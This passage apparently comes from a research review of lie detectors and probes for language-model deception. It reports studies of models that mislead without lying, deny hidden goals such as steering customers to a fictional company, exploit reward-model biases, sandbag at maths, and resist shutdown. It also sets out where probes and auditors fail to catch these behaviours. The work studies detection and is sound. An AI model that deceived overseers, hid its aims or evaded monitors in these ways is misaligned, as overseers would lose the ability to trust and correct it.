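In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from models instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the published code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

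Thresholds matter a lot because most of what a deployed model says is honest. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had a high AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

That probe was also run on the activations of a different model from the one that did the falsifying. The agents were Gemini models, and the researchers replayed the text of their work through GLM-4.7-Flash. So the probe must have picked up signs of falsification that a reader could find in the text, rather than the Gemini models' beliefs.

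A better test of whether a probe detects beliefs uses cases where the text doesn't reveal that a statement is false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, regardless of intent. They trained probes on about 150,000 conversations, mostly ones in which the text exposes the falsehood, such as an assistant misreporting a result it has received. They then tested the probes on multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The test prompt included a hint pointing to a different answer, and the model sometimes followed it.

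After each answer, the researchers added a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe separated the model's own answers from those it took from the answer key almost perfectly. Simply comparing how likely the model was to say "yes" or "no" also separated them almost perfectly, so the probe was unnecessary for these models.

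Detectors may also learn features specific to one kind of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own conversations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds.

Some of those "lies" may have been honest mistakes. In one set-up, a star beside an option led models to choose it, and they then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice. If so, the explanation is an honest mistake, and training could not teach the model to recognise it as a lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed.

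It is also unclear whether probes detect anything like an intention. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, and only half of them ranked among the top three at detecting their own kind. The probes may share a signal of intent to deceive, which would tell us something about desire, but the study doesn't settle this. Smith and colleagues warn that there may be no shared signal. Similarly, a chess program that searches for good moves can often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without having any representation of discovered attacks.

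### Misleading without lying

Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. The café assistant could tell the owner that two cafés on the street have been open for twenty years and leave out the nine that closed. The assistant believes what it says, so a lie detector would not flag it. *AgentDecept* shows that this limits detection in practice. When the researchers included concealment and equivocation among the behaviors to be detected, detection caught 35.9% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate.

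Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and running a falsehood detector on its answers. An investigator might ask, "Were you trying to give the owner a false impression?" If the model was, it has to admit this or lie about it.

This cleverly replaces a question about what the assistant wants with one about what it believes it wants. But it fails if the assistant has no accurate belief about its own aims. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals and isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

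### Models with a known belief

Researchers could test their tools properly on models whose beliefs and aims they already knew, so they have tried to make some. One way to implant a belief is to write many documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true, and train a model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how deep such beliefs go. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, the method works only sometimes, and less well for implausible claims. A Llama model changed its beliefs after training on documents that it rated as highly likely to be machine-written, which is odd because a person who noticed that a newspaper was fake would normally stop believing it.

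Researchers who implant a belief in a model still have to check whether the training worked, using the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can't use the easiest method, which is to ask the model.

Cooney and colleagues avoid this problem by studying beliefs that affect other tasks. They trained Qwen models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", one model wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new tasks where gender mattered but nobody mentioned it, Qwen 3.5 models trained to assume a particular gender did so 60% of the time, and Qwen 3.6 models did so 78% of the time. This behavior is close to the condition that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use", and it is better evidence of a belief than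 any statement the models make about that belief.

### Models with a known aim

One of the most convincing examples of an implanted aim comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's replies during training, by exploiting their biases. They also trained it to refuse to admit this. Cooney and colleagues consider the checks on this model among the strongest in the field, because the model also exploited biases that the researchers had held back from this part of the training.

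A stored habit would cover only the biases the model had practised exploiting. To exploit a new one, the model apparently had to combine a belief about what reward models like with an aim of pleasing them. The rats passed a similar test when they pressed less for a food that had made them ill.

For most other models with hidden behaviours, there is much weaker evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little sign that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. So they trained 13 models that reason about the hidden behaviour in writing, and discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. One type, similar to the café assistant, gives uncritical praise when the user seems to be an Anthropic researcher and balanced feedback to everyone else.

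Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly labeled honest. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
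| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This method had an advantage, though, because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with probes that read many layers and tokens at once. They tested seven of the same kinds of model and one new one, asking each whether it had a particular hidden goal. In five of the eight, the AUROC for telling false denials from honest ones was between 0.90 and 0.997. Part of the improvement may come from how they chose cases, since they kept only lies that a monitor had spotted in the written reasoning and honest denials that it had passed. Measuring how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" gave the same median AUROC as the probes, 0.91.

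They trained their new model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, and to deny doing so. It behaves normally with customers on the free plan. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free customers asked, the model gave the same denials, but the probe flagged only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character who serves free customers doesn't believe it has the goal. It doesn't pursue the goal either, so its denials may well be sincere. But an auditor who tested only the free version would have concluded that the network was safe.

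The probe also did badly (AUROC 0.63) on a model trained to underperform at maths in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model often didn't believe it was underperforming on purpose. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The rise fits their explanation, but the example also made the test easier, because the model's denial now contradicted something in the text, and the probe had been trained mostly on such contradictions.

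If they are right about the maths model, training gave it a tendency but no belief about that tendency for the probe to detect, so a tool that finds beliefs won't necessarily find aims. A lie detector can reveal an aim only when the model believes it has that aim and denies it. Other tools that read a model's internals haven't clearly solved this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that in a 2026 test by Abhay Sheshadri and others, such tools did not improve an AI agent's performance at auditing models for hidden behaviour.

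### Explaining misbehaviour afterwards

Investigators often have to infer a model's motive from a single strange action. In one experiment, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with one letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, and frequently went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt his plan. The wrong letter on its own looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead him, but the explanation would be an odd thing to tell someone it hoped to fool. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to give a letter, though it may also have tried to deceive him and failed to conceal the attempt.

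One way to tell an honest mistake from a different aim is to change the situation slightly and see how the model's behaviour changes. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated whether models resisted being shut down because of self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. If researchers rewrite the instructions so that shutdown clearly comes first, a confused model should comply, while one that wants to keep running has as much reason to resist as before.

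A model's written reasoning can also help. If it states a plan to deceive, there is little doubt that the model meant to deceive. But Smith and colleagues point out that a model may deceive without writing the plan down. If researchers label such cases as honest, they will end up with a detector for deception that the model puts in writing, and future models may need to write down less of their reasoning.

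Newer tools are designed to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to explain another model's activations. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. These tools come closer than probes to the thought log that Chalmers proposed, because a sentence can express an attitude as well as a topic. An investigator would learn far more from "The plan is weak, but the owner wants to hear that it's good" than from a high score for "weak".

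It is difficult to know when to trust the translation, because a language model can write a plausible account of almost anything. Cooney and colleagues note that in practice it is hard to get evidence from such tools that is both reliable and general. Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles as one of several checks when investigating the model that underperformed at maths.

An investigator can at least treat a translation as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose the text suggests that the café assistant thinks the plan is weak and wants to please the owner. The devaluation test, with an owner who hates praise, would check whether the assistant wants to please the owner. To check the belief, the investigator could tell the assistant that the landlord has halved the rent. If the translation is right, the assistant's private forecast should improve while its praise stays much the same.
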